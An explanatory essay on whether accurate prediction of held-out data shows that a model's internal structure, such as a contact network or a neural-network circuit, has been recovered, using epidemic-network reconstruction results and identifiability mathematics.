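# Does accurate prediction of held-out behaviour show that a model's internal structure has been recovered?

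## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers often study a system whose inside they cannot observe by fitting a model to its behaviour. They choose a family of models, adjust the parameters until the output matches the recorded behaviour, and then test the fitted model on data they kept out of the fitting. Held-out accuracy is how well the model predicts those data. A high score is evidence against the simplest failure, in which the model only reproduces its training data. Researchers may also conclude from a high score that the model's internal structure must resemble the system's. This inference comes up when epidemiologists estimate who infects whom from the course of an outbreak, when biologists work out which genes regulate which, and when AI researchers explain how a neural network arrives at its answers.

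Without further assumptions the inference is invalid, and a line of probability is enough to show it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets it out this way. Let $o$ stand for everything anyone observes, $z$ for a hidden mechanism, and $p(o)$ for the distribution of the observations. Any rule $q(z \mid o)$ that attaches hidden mechanisms to observations gives a complete model,

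$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o),$$

and summing over $z$ returns the same $p(o)$ whatever the rule. So every choice of $q$ fits the observations perfectly, future draws from $p(o)$ included, while the accounts of the hidden part can differ as much as one likes.

Real models come with equations, which may leave only one mechanism compatible with the data. The question is when they do, and whether accurate prediction is evidence of it. It can be very weak evidence. In *Predicting network dynamics without requiring the knowledge of the interaction graph*, Prasse and Van Mieghem (2022) accurately forecast a simulated epidemic using a graph that bore no resemblance to the true contact network.

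### Graphs and neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. In a contact network the nodes are people or communities, and a link joins two that meet. The weighted adjacency matrix $A$ stores the graph as a square table: the entry $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from node $j$ to node $i$, and it is zero where there is no link. The pattern of links and their strengths are separate matters. Prasse and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Predicting Dynamics on Networks Hardly Depends on the Topology*, call the first the topology and the second the interaction strengths. Two small graphs, each with two nodes, show the difference:

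$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The non-zero entries are in the same places, so the two graphs have the same links. The link from node 2 to node 1 is twice as strong in $\hat{A}$.

Dynamics on a graph means that each node has a state, such as its probability of being infected, and that the state changes over time under the influence of the node's neighbours. The general form is

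$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\, g(x_i, x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the state of node $i$, $f_i$ describes what the node would do on its own, and $g$ describes the effect of one node on another. In the simplest epidemic model with recovery, $f_i = -\delta_i x_i$, with $\delta_i$ the recovery rate, and $g = (1 - x_i)x_j$: infection needs a susceptible person at one end of the link and an infected one at the other. Two different problems start from the same recorded curves. As Keliger and Horváth (2025), in *Why is it easier to predict the epidemic curve than to reconstruct*, state them, the reconstruction problem is to find the link weights from the curves up to some time $T_0$, and the prediction problem is to continue the curves past $T_0$.

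A neural network also consists of nodes and weighted links, arranged in layers. Each node, or neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias vector $b$ turns an input vector $x$ into $\max(0, Wx + b)$, with the maximum taken entry by entry. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good.

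A circuit is a part of a neural network that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it as a subgraph of the network with at least one path from input to output. One way to score a circuit is to run it with the rest of the network removed and measure the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. They call this share the circuit error. Their definition of a full explanation also includes a mapping from the neurons' activity to the steps of an algorithm, for instance "this neuron computes the AND of the two inputs".

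### What "structure" can mean

In a neural network, recovering the structure could mean recovering the exact weights. That is impossible from inputs and outputs alone, because different weights can give the same function. A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the output unchanged for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such changes, writes this condition as $f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters and $g$ is the change. ReLU networks always have two families of symmetries. The first reorders the neurons within a layer, along with their connections. The second multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 3, no bias and outgoing weight 2 contributes $2\max(0, 3x)$, and so does one with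 incoming weight 6, no bias and outgoing weight 1.

This suggests a more reasonable target, the weights up to symmetries. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call a network's parameters identifiable when every other parameter setting of the same architecture that computes the same function can be reached by reordering and rescaling neurons. Contact networks are easier to recover in this one respect. In Prasse and Van Mieghem's set-up, the epidemic modeller observes each node's state separately, so swapping two nodes would visibly change the curves, whereas someone who sees only a neural network's outputs can't observe its hidden neurons.

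Structure can also mean the algorithm, or the circuit that carries it out. Two networks with quite different weights might compute their answers by the same steps. Knowing all of a network's weights also doesn't establish which steps it uses. Méloux and colleagues had every weight of their small networks and still found many circuits that fitted equally well. Someone who extracts a network's weights perfectly may therefore have made no progress in identifying its algorithm.

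### Four kinds of held-out test

The claim that a model "predicts unseen data" can refer to tests of very different strength. The weakest test is usually to observe a process up to some point and predict the rest of the same trajectory. In the epidemic work, for example, the observations and predictions lie on one curve from one starting state. If the process has settled into a narrow range of states by the time the forecast begins, the forecast stays within that range.

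Machine learning more often uses new cases from the same distribution. The researcher sets aside a random share of the examples before fitting and scores the model on those. Because the mix of cases is the same as in fitting, a feature of the system that rarely matters in that mix will barely affect the score.

Cases from another distribution are harder to predict. In *Think before you fit*, a guide to parameter estimation in biology, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) warn that parameters which made no difference in the fitted conditions can become critical in new ones. Differences between explanations can also matter only in new cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers two explanations of how a machine translation system handles gender. The system may use gender directly, or it may use the person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations give the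 same result when researchers repeat the analysis, and they differ only in what they predict for cases unlike the original data.

The remaining test is an internal intervention, in which researchers set a component inside the system to a chosen value and observe the effect on the output. This requires access to the system and a fitted model whose parts correspond to the system's parts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain what intervention adds in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If the activity in one layer of a language model accurately predicts whether the model will refuse a request, an earlier layer might still be causing both the activity and the refusal. Changing the activity directly can rule that out, whereas predictive accuracy can't, however high it is. Even so, a successful intervention shows only that the component matters under the conditions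 tried, and another component might matter just as much.

### Identifiability and conditioning

Whether data can reveal a model's structure depends on two properties, structural and practical identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free observations of a given kind are compatible with only one structure. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter structurally identifiable when $y(p) = y(p')$ implies $p_i = p'_i$, meaning that equal outputs require equal values of that parameter. A parameter is practically identifiable if finite, noisy or rounded data suffice to estimate it to useful accuracy. Definitions of practical identifiability differ. Wieland and colleagues require only that every confidence interval be finite, while Preston and colleagues require that the uncertainty be acceptably small.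 The latter definition is the one that matters for judging whether anyone has recovered a structure.

A system with two inputs and two hidden numbers shows both properties. It takes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and returns $a x_1 + b x_2$. The input (1, 1) gives 2, and the input (1, 1.001) gives 2.001, so

$$a + b = 2, \qquad a + 1.001b = 2.001.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $0.001b = 0.001$, so $a = b = 1$. This is the only solution, so the structure is identifiable. If the last number were 2.002 instead, the subtraction would leave $0.001b = 0.002$, and the solution would be $a = 0$, $b = 2$. An error of one part in two thousand in one measurement would therefore remove one of the two connections from the solution and double the other.

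This inverse problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the data cause large changes in the solution. The condition number measures how much relative errors can be amplified in the worst case, and for these two equations it is about 4,000. If both outputs are rounded to three decimals, each can be off by up to 0.0005, and every value of $b$ from 0 to 2 is consistent with the rounded values.

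The wrong solution still predicts well for inputs close to the original ones. For (1, 1.0005) it predicts 2.001, while the correct solution predicts 2.0005. But the predictions are far apart for (1, −1), where the wrong solution gives −2 and the correct one gives 0. The gap is always $x_2 - x_1$, so both models would score very well on a held-out test whose inputs, like the original ones, have $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly equal. Predictions for such inputs depend almost entirely on the sum $a + b$, which the data determine well, and hardly at all on the difference $a - b$, which the data barely constrain. Preston and colleagues make the general point that a combination of parameters can be practically identifiable when the separate parameters are not.

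The observations have too little excitation, which is the number of independent directions of the input space that they exercise. The two inputs above point in different directions, but rounding to two decimals turns 1.001 into 1.00 and makes them identical. The numerical rank, which is the number of directions that stand out above rounding error, then drops from two to one. Choosing better inputs is a much easier fix than improving the instruments. If the experimenter replaces the second input with (1, −1), the equations become $a + b = 2$ and $a - b = 0$, and the same rounding to three decimals now fixes $a$ and $b$ to within 0.0005.

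If the second input had been (2, 2), its equation, $2a + 2b = 4$, would have repeated the first, and every pair that sums to 2 would have fit exactly. This is a different kind of failure, a structural one. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) stresses that more data of the same kind will not repair it. A modeller can still force a single answer by adding a preference, such as one for solutions with as few non-zero numbers as possible. Here that preference would pick either $a = 2$, $b = 0$ or $a = 0$, $b = 2$, and both are wrong.

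In one real dataset, the reconstruction became unique well before it stopped gaining stability. Meng and Wang (2026), in *Decoding Gene Regulatory Networks from Single-Cell RNA Velocity*, inferred which genes regulate which in a line of human cells from 151 experiments, each of which disturbed the activity of a gene. When they added the experiments in random order, they needed a median of 42 before the equations had a unique solution. Between 50 and 151 experiments, a measure of how tightly the data constrain the least certain direction still rose almost 400-fold. They then predicted the outcome of experiments left out of the fit, and found that the recovered network did not improve the predictions for every gene. A stable, uniquely determined reconstruction therefore does not guarantee accurate prediction either, for instance because the assumed equations may be wrong.

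### Why interpretability depends on this

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model computes its outputs. It makes claims about the model's internal structure, and the evidence for them is often successful prediction. One common method has a program write a short description of what activates an internal feature of a language model, and scores the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on held-out text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score shows that the description separates texts that activate the feature from those that do not, but does not show what the feature does in the computation. Such scores can be high even for random structure.

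*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a language model with random weights that processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell positive from negative reviews with some accuracy, on sentences held out from the classifier's training. This is probably because the words of a review carry its sentiment, and random weights scramble that information without destroying all of it. The model had no learned mechanism for recognising sentiment, although the classifier's accuracy might have suggested one.

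One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, which values an explanation for supporting prediction and control. *Dead Salmons* builds on it, treating explanations as simplified stand-ins that answer a declared set of questions about the system. That standard is defensible as long as the questions stay within the declared set. Either solution of the two equations is a good stand-in for inputs near (1, 1), but only one of them is for (1, −1), and it is almost impossible to tell which from their scores near (1, 1).

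## Six simulated networks predicted from the wrong graph

Prasse and Van Mieghem worked with simulated processes, so they had the true graph at hand and could compare the fitted one with it. Their simulations follow the general equation given earlier, in which $f_i$ is a node's own dynamics and $g$ the effect of one node on another. For a disease that people can catch again after recovering, this becomes the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model:

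$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\delta_i x_i + (1 - x_i)\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,x_j.$$

The sum is the infection pressure on person $i$, and the graph appears in the equation only in this sum. Two graphs that give every person the same pressure at every moment therefore produce the same epidemic.

### Six processes on real graphs

Besides the epidemic they simulated five other processes, each on a graph that other researchers had measured.

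| Process | State of a node | $g(x_i, x_j)$ | Graph | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra competition | Size of a species' population | $-x_i x_j$ | Food web of Little Rock Lake | 183 | 2,494 |
| Mutualistic populations | Size of an insect species' population | $x_i x_j^2/(1 + x_j^2)$ | Insects that share plants in a Kyoto beech forest | 679 | 30,905 |
| Michaelis–Menten regulation | Activity of a gene | $x_j^h/(1 + x_j^h)$ | Gene regulation in yeast | 620 | 869 |
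| SIS epidemic | Probability of infection | $(1 - x_i)x_j$ | Face-to-face contacts of visitors to an exhibition | 410 | 5,530 |
| Kuramoto oscillators | Phase of an oscillator | $\sin(x_i - x_j)$ | Connections between human brain regions | 78 | 696 |
| Wilson–Cowan firing | Activity of a neuron | $1/(1 + e^{-\tau(x_j - \mu)})$ | Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 282 | 2,994 |

Only the pattern of links is real. According to the 2020 preprint, Prasse and Van Mieghem drew the strength of each link at random between 0.5 and 1.5 and started the nodes in random states. In the epidemic, every visitor began with an infection probability between 0 and 0.1. They scaled the recovery rates to give a basic reproduction number of 1.5, because at 1 or below the disease dies out. Because the data are simulated, they obey the assumed equations exactly, which makes the test much easier than a real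 outbreak would be.

### Fitting the surrogate

The method takes $f_i$ and $g$ as known and estimates the weights $a_{ij}$ from the states of all nodes over the first fifth of the simulated period, in 100 equal steps. Dividing the change in a node's state over one step by the length of the step gives an approximate rate of change. Subtracting $f_i$ leaves the contribution of the node's neighbours, which is a sum of the known values $g(x_i, x_j)$ multiplied by the unknown weights. The equations are therefore linear in the weights, though nonlinear in the states, and the method can fit the weights with an ordinary regression for each node.

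For a visitor to the exhibition, the regression has 100 equations and 410 unknowns, one for each possible incoming link. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly. To get a single answer, Prasse and Van Mieghem used the LASSO, a form of regression that adds a charge for every unit of weight. For each node $i$ it minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(\frac{x_i[k+1] - x_i[k]}{\Delta t} - f_i(x_i[k]) - \sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{a}_{ij}\,g(x_i[k], x_j[k])\right)^2 + \rho_i\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{a}_{ij}, \qquad \hat{a}_{ij} \ge 0,$$

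where $x_i[k]$ is the state after $k$ steps and $n = 100$. The first part measures the misfit. The second is the charge, and a larger $\rho_i$ sets more weights to exactly zero.

They used held-out data to choose $\rho_i$. In the version the preprint describes, they used the first 80% of the observed steps for fitting and the last 20% for validation. For each node, they tried 20 values of $\rho_i$, kept the one whose weights best predicted the node's rate of change in the validation steps, and refitted on all 100 steps with that value. The resulting graph was wrong even though held-out accuracy had helped select it. But the 20 candidates differed only in how strongly the penalty pushed weights towards zero, and the true weights may not have been close to any of them.

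To forecast, they started from the last observed state and ran the same equation with the fitted matrix $\hat{A}$ in place of $A$. In the preprint, they called $\hat{A}$ an estimate of the network. By 2022 they were calling it a surrogate, and they warned readers in a footnote not to interpret it as an estimate of the true matrix.

### Good forecasts and bad links

The forecasts stayed accurate to the end of the simulated period, five times the observation time, for every system except the Kuramoto oscillators, where they stayed accurate until about twice the observation time. The oscillators are the only one of the six systems that does not settle into a steady state, so the other five were easier to forecast late in the period.

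| Process | Mean forecast error | Plotted states reach about | AUC of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra competition | 0.0018 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Mutualistic populations | 0.39 | 800 | 0.51 |
| Michaelis–Menten regulation | 0.014 | 2 | 0.57 |
| SIS epidemic | 0.0013 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Kuramoto oscillators | 0.10 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Wilson–Cowan firing | 0.088 | 80 | 0.53 |

Each error is averaged over all nodes and forecast times and is in its own model's units, so errors in different rows can be compared only relative to the scale in the next column. In the epidemic model, the forecast probability of infection was off by about a tenth of a percentage point on average.

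The last column gives the AUC for the links, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true link has a larger weight in the surrogate than a randomly chosen absent one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. Each of the six scores comes from a single run of its process, the same run used for the forecasts.

An AUC near 0.5 doesn't quite prove that the surrogate's links are wrong. A sparse surrogate with only a handful of links, all correct, would also score just above 0.5, because most of its weights are exactly zero and those pairs all tie. In their 2022 paper, Prasse and Van Mieghem also counted the links ending at each node and compared the distribution of these counts between the surrogate and the true graph. The distributions differed strongly for four processes and were similar for two, the worm's neurons and the yeast genes. If the worm's surrogate has about as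 many links as the true graph, an AUC of 0.53 means that roughly one in ten of its links is correct, even though the number of links per neuron looks right. Placing the same number of links at random would get about one in 27 correct.

For yeast, the same calculation shows that about one in seven of the inferred links is real, compared with fewer than one in 400 if links were placed at random. The paper's phrase "no similarity" is therefore too strong for yeast, but most of the links are still wrong, and these errors don't make the forecast less accurate.

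The surrogate can even consist of several disconnected pieces when the true graph is connected. If such a surrogate were the real network, an infection in one piece could never reach the others.

### Agitation modes

The explanation lies in how little the states move. The state of the exhibition's visitors at any moment is a list of 410 numbers, but these numbers do not vary independently during an outbreak. To a good approximation,

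$$x(t) \approx \sum_{p=1}^{m} c_p(t)\,y_p,$$

where each $y_p$ is a fixed pattern across all the nodes and $c_p(t)$ is the strength of that pattern at time $t$. Prasse and Van Mieghem call these patterns agitation modes. To find them, they put the observed states side by side in a matrix and computed its leading left singular vectors, which are the perpendicular directions that capture most of the observed states.

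They took 15 modes from the first fifth of each simulation and checked how well combinations of them could reproduce the states in the remaining four fifths. For the epidemic, the mean gap was 0.00008. They computed the strengths $c_p(t)$ from the later states, so this is not yet a forecast. But the small gap means that the epidemic stayed almost entirely within the small space of states it had explored in the first fifth.

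Now suppose that the approximation is exact. A surrogate forecasts perfectly if it always gives each node the same total effect from its neighbours as the true graph does:

$$\sum_{j}\hat{a}_{ij}\,g(x_i(t), x_j(t)) = \sum_{j}a_{ij}\,g(x_i(t), x_j(t)) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } t.$$

In the SIS model the factor $1 - x_i$ appears on both sides, so it is enough that $\hat{A}x(t) = Ax(t)$. And since $x(t)$ is always a combination of the modes, it is enough that

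$$\hat{A}y_p = Ay_p \quad \text{for } p = 1, \dots, m.$$

The surrogate only has to agree with the true matrix on the modes. With 15 modes and 410 nodes, this gives $15 \times 410 = 6{,}150$ equations for the matrix's $410^2 = 168{,}100$ entries. Each visitor's 410 incoming weights must satisfy only 15 equations, which leaves 395 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the epidemic. Requiring the weights to be non-negative rules out many of these matrices, but evidently not all the wrong ones.

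A three-node example from the preprint makes this concrete. Node 1 has a single incoming link, of strength 2 from node 3, so the first row of $A$ is $(0, 0, 2)$. Prasse and Van Mieghem suppose, for the sake of illustration, that nodes 2 and 3 are in the same state at all times. The state then has two modes, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, and node 1 changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = f_1(x_1) + 2g(x_1, x_3) = f_1(x_1) + 2g(x_1, x_2).$$

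The second equality holds because $x_2 = x_3$. A surrogate whose first row is $(0, 2, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0, 2)$ predicts node 1 perfectly, yet it includes a false link from node 2 and omits the real one from node 3. Any other split of the total weight, such as $(0, 1.2, 0.8)$, predicts node 1 equally well. The LASSO penalty doesn't help choose among them, because it depends on the sum of the weights, which is always 2.

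The two rows give different results when nodes 2 and 3 have different infection probabilities. If node 2 has an infection probability of 0.1 and node 3 has one of 0.5, the true infection pressure on node 1 is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, while the surrogate gives $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. Someone who used the surrogate to decide whom to vaccinate would choose node 2, which would not directly benefit node 1.

This also explains why the held-out data did not expose the wrong graph. The validation steps came from the end of the observed period, and the forecast period followed directly after. Both consist of nearly the same modes as the steps used for fitting, so the surrogate and the true graph would give similar predictions throughout.

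Prasse and Van Mieghem used 15 modes for all six processes for simplicity, but some processes need more. For the food web and the insects, the surrogate's forecast was several times more accurate than the 15-mode approximation, so the fit must have captured further modes there. The exact number matters less to the argument than the fact that it is far below the number of nodes. They report that, over a fixed time interval, the number stays constant as the network grows.

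The 2022 paper lists special cases in which the reason for the small number of modes is known. If every node is linked to every other, the SIS model has exactly two modes. If the reproduction number is close to 1, it has approximately one, whatever the graph. If the nodes fall into groups such that all members of a group receive the same total weight from each group, the modes follow from the groups. For general graphs, the paper reports numerical evidence and leaves the theory to future work, but a proof now exists for SIS epidemics on large graphs.

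### Thirty-two directions for a thousand nodes

The brain graph suggests that a lack of data alone doesn't explain the wrong graphs, even though Prasse and Van Mieghem recorded only 100 steps for 410 unknowns. The brain graph has 78 nodes, and so fewer unknowns than equations, but its surrogate still scored only 0.54.

They tested the suspicion directly in the preprint, under conditions that favour reconstruction. They generated random graphs by the Barabási–Albert method, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links. They observed the whole simulated period, in 1,000 steps, instead of a fifth of it, and used exact rates of change instead of approximations. For an SIS epidemic on 1,000 nodes, each node's regression then has 1,000 equations for 1,000 unknowns. If the equations were independent, their only solution would be the true weights.

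The numerical rank of these equations never exceeded 32. Of the 1,000 directions in which a node's incoming weights could vary, the data constrained at most 32 by more than the computer's rounding error. Making the network larger did not raise the rank much, so the share of unconstrained directions grows with network size.

In the SIS model, the regression's row for time $t$ is the list of states $x(t)$ multiplied by the number $1 - x_i(t)$. If all the states are linear combinations of $m$ modes, so are all the rows, and the rank cannot exceed $m$. Other interaction functions can transform the states nonlinearly before they enter the regression, which can raise the rank above $m$. Prasse and Van Mieghem prove a looser limit for that case, which is 66 for ten modes and a second-degree interaction.

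This failure is practical in the sense defined earlier. The state may have small components outside the 32 directions, and with infinitely precise arithmetic they might determine the graph. Recovering them would require distinguishing states that agree to about 16 digits. Real case counts are accurate to perhaps two or three digits, so in an actual outbreak far fewer than 32 directions would be distinguishable. Prasse and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Network Reconstruction and Prediction of Epidemic Outbreaks*, describe the equations for the contact network as severely ill-conditioned for a broader family of epidemic models too, in which each node is a group of people.

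### Where the surrogate stops working

Agitation modes depend on where the process starts, so an outbreak that begins with different people can produce modes on which the surrogate need not match the true graph. In the preprint, Prasse and Van Mieghem warn that the fitted matrix may be useless for forecasts from a different starting state, and report simulations that confirm this. In the 2022 paper, they are a little milder, expecting lower accuracy from a new start unless the new modes resemble the old ones or the matrix was fitted to many trajectories, which also begins to reveal the true graph. They expect forecasts to work less well for local disease outbreaks, whose starting points vary a lot, than for news on a social network, which often spreads from the same few accounts.

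So the forecasts in the table above are the weakest kind of held-out test, because they only continue a single trajectory. Forecasting from a different starting state is a harder test, and it distinguishes the surrogate from the true graph even if no one inspects the links.

If an experimenter could change the states of many nodes independently, those states would also no longer be confined to a few modes, and Prasse and Van Mieghem accept that the graph might then be recoverable. They had no such control in their simulations, and epidemiologists rarely have it in practice.

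The method also needs the functions $f_i$ and $g$ and the state of every node. The authors argue that not knowing the functions would make prediction harder without making reconstruction any easier. The graph must stay fixed, whereas real people change their contacts during an epidemic, sometimes because of it. Finally, the equations are deterministic but infection is random, so the result carries over only where equations for the average describe the random process well. The method did tolerate moderate noise in the observations.

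Near the end of the 2022 paper, Prasse and Van Mieghem write that their finding that a few modes suffice for prediction "might provide insight" into why deep learning works so well irrespective of network topology. They compare a neural network in training, whose architecture stays fixed while its weights change step by step, to a graph that stays fixed while the states of its nodes change. They add that their equation does not directly describe deep learning. In a footnote, they accept the usual explanations of deep learning's success, namely large amounts of data, more computing power, and users who tolerate somewhat inaccurate answers if they come quickly. They ran no experiment on a neural network, and their remark about why such networks predict well does not address whether anyone could recover a network's weights or circuits from its behaviour.

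### Later work with fewer assumptions

In *ASIND*, Kang, Gao and colleagues (2026) inferred the equations as well as the graph. Their algorithm fits the graph with the functions held fixed, then fits the functions from a library of candidates with the graph held fixed, and repeats both steps until the result stops changing. They tested it on four processes, each on three kinds of artificial graph, and forecast 100 steps ahead. The average forecast error was below 0.4% for SIS epidemics, Lotka–Volterra competition and gene regulation, and between 1% and 3.4% for Kuramoto oscillators.

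Kang and colleagues compared the graphs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of links two graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical graphs score 100%. The fitted graphs scored between 2.4% and 18.75%. The paper doesn't give a score for guessing, but we can estimate it roughly. In the Erdős–Rényi graphs, where each possible link exists with probability 0.1, a random graph with the right number of links would score about 5%. In the Watts–Strogatz graphs, where nodes have four neighbours on average, it would score about 15%. Two of the four Erdős–Rényi results clearly beat chance, and none of the Watts–Strogatz results did.

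This experiment agrees with the earlier one, but the cause may be partly different. These graphs had only 16 nodes, and fifteen modes would come close to determining a 16-by-16 matrix. So either the simulations excited far fewer modes than that, or the freedom to adjust the functions made the graph harder to recover. For example, doubling all the weights into a node and halving the coefficient of its interaction function leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But this can't explain the low scores, because the Jaccard index ignores the strength of links.

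Accurate forecasts may not even require links. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Time Series of Networked Dynamical Systems without Knowing Topology*, trained neural networks that build a hidden pattern of interactions from the first part of each time series. They were not trying to recover the true graph and did not compare it with the hidden pattern, so their main results do not show whether the models that forecast well had recovered it. One of their baselines is more informative, because it forecasts each node only from that node's own past. For SIS epidemics on Erdős–Rényi graphs, its average error was 1.2%, against 1.0% for the better of their two models with interactions. The links mattered more on scale-free graphs, where a few nodes have very many neighbours. The errors there were 19% and 8%, although the baseline's results varied widely.

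In *Predicting Higher-Order Dynamics With Unknown Hypergraph Topology*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) studied group contagion on hypergraphs, whose links can join more than two nodes. In their model, a group infects one of its members only through the combined activity of all the others, so the equation multiplies their states together. They replaced the unknown table of who belongs to which group with a surrogate matrix and trained it on one simulated outbreak. They then forecast a second outbreak from a new starting state, drawn at random from the same range as the first. On six real hypergraphs, including school contacts and email lists, the forecasts were accurate for four and poor for two.

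The trained matrix contains arbitrary real numbers, including negative ones, so it doesn't describe any possible set of groups. Zhou and colleagues also added up each row, which for the true table gives the number of groups that a node belongs to. In the four hypergraphs with accurate forecasts, these sums correlated almost perfectly with the true numbers. In the other two, the correlation was weaker. Good prediction therefore did go along with recovering how many groups each node belongs to, though not which ones. This resembles the two-input example in the previous section, where the data determined the sum $a + b$ well but the separate values hardly at all. When all the nodes are in broadly similar states, the pressure on a node depends mostly on how many groups surround it, so a surrogate that got this number wrong would forecast badly. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many of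 the actual groups could be read off the matrix.

They also ran the 2022 method, which assumes that infection passes between pairs, on the same contagion. Its forecasts failed on all six hypergraphs. The poor predictions thus showed that the equation had the wrong form, an error that the method's freedom to choose links could not compensate for.

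## A proof for epidemics: prediction is stable, reconstruction is not

Prasse and Van Mieghem claimed that an epidemic on a general graph stays close to a few modes, and supported this with simulations and a few special cases. Keliger and Horváth proved a version of the claim for SIS epidemics in large, densely mixing populations. They showed that a badly wrong graph can reproduce the epidemic to any chosen accuracy if the network is large enough, and that a close enough fit to the past guarantees an accurate forecast up to any fixed date.

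### The model and the two problems

The nodes in their model are communities, such as the districts of a city. Community $i$ contains a share $\pi_i$ of the population, and $z_i(t)$ is the share of its members who are infected at time $t$. The equation is the SIS model again, with each community's influence multiplied by its size:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = -\gamma_i z_i + (1 - z_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,\pi_j z_j.$$

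Here $\gamma_i$ is the recovery rate and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of contact between communities $i$ and $j$, which is the same in both directions. The sum is the infection pressure on community $i$. For most of their results, Keliger and Horváth require every weight to lie between a positive minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$. Every community then has some contact with every other, so reconstructing the graph means finding the weights rather than detecting absent links.

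The modeller knows the sizes, the recovery rates and the exact curves up to time $T_0$. Any weights that correctly continue the curves to a later time $T$ are good enough for prediction.

### When the curves determine the graph

Because the recovery rates are known, the modeller can calculate the infection pressure on each community directly from its curve:

$$\alpha_i(t) = \frac{dz_i/dt + \gamma_i z_i}{1 - z_i}.$$

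Let $A$ be the matrix with entries $a_{ij} = w_{ij}\pi_j$. Then $\alpha(t) = Az(t)$ at every moment, and the task is to solve this for $A$. Whether it has a single solution depends on the Gram matrix of the curves,

$$G = \int_0^{T_0} z(t)\,z(t)^{\mathsf T}\,dt, \qquad G_{ij} = \int_0^{T_0} z_i(t)\,z_j(t)\,dt.$$

For any list of numbers $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$, the Gram matrix satisfies

$$v^{\mathsf T} G v = \int_0^{T_0} \Big(\sum_j v_j z_j(t)\Big)^2 dt.$$

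The right-hand side is zero only if the combination $\sum_j v_j z_j(t)$ is zero throughout the observation. So $G$ is invertible exactly when the only such combination is the one with every $v_j = 0$.

Suppose first that $G$ is invertible and that another matrix $\hat{A}$ produces the same curves. The same curves imply the same pressures, so $\hat{A}z(t) = Az(t)$ at all times. Each row of $\hat{A} - A$ is then a list $v$ whose combination with the curves is always zero. Because $G$ is invertible, the only such list is all zeros, so $\hat{A} = A$ and the graph is recoverable.

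Now suppose that $G$ is not invertible, so some non-zero $v$ has $\sum_j v_j z_j(t) = 0$ throughout. Change the weights to

$$\hat{w}_{ij} = w_{ij} - \varepsilon\,\frac{v_i v_j}{\pi_i \pi_j}.$$

The pressure on community $i$ changes by $-\varepsilon\,(v_i/\pi_i)\sum_j v_j z_j(t)$, which is zero, so the new graph produces exactly the same epidemic. Every true weight is at least $m$, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps all the new weights positive, and no one can rule out the new graph as impossible.

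When $G$ is invertible, there is also an explicit formula for the graph. Multiplying $\alpha(t) = Az(t)$ by $z(t)^{\mathsf T}$ on the right and integrating gives

$$A = \left(\int_0^{T_0} \alpha(t)\,z(t)^{\mathsf T}\,dt\right) G^{-1}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\pi_j}.$$

Observing the epidemic for longer cannot make an unrecoverable graph recoverable. The solutions of the SIS equation are so smooth that a combination of curves that is zero over any stretch of time must be zero at all times. For the same reason, a wrong graph that reproduces the curves exactly up to $T_0$ will also reproduce them at all later times.

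Angulo, Moreno and colleagues (2015), in *Fundamental limitations of network reconstruction*, derived the same criterion for network dynamics in general, with the interaction functions in place of the states. Engineers who estimate a system's parameters from its behaviour call it persistent excitation.

### Two communities with nearly equal curves

An invertible Gram matrix gives a unique answer, but that answer may still be useless in practice. Suppose two communities of equal size, with every weight equal to 1 and no recovery, are observed for two units of time. Both face the same infection pressure, so their curves differ only because their starting levels differ, and the gap shrinks as the epidemic proceeds. The average share infected at the start is always 30%.

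Suppose the measured pressure on the first community is too high. The error is 0.001 at the start and shrinks in proportion to the difference between the curves. The true pressure rises from 0.3 to 0.76, so the error is at most a third of a percent. The table gives the weights the formula then returns. Its last column compares the true network with one that has no contact between the two communities and twice as much contact within each ($w_{11} = w_{22} = 2$, $w_{12} = 0$).

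| Infected at the start | Condition number of $G$ | Estimated $w_{11}$ and $w_{12}$ | Largest gap between the curves of the true and the unlinked network |
|---|---|---|---|
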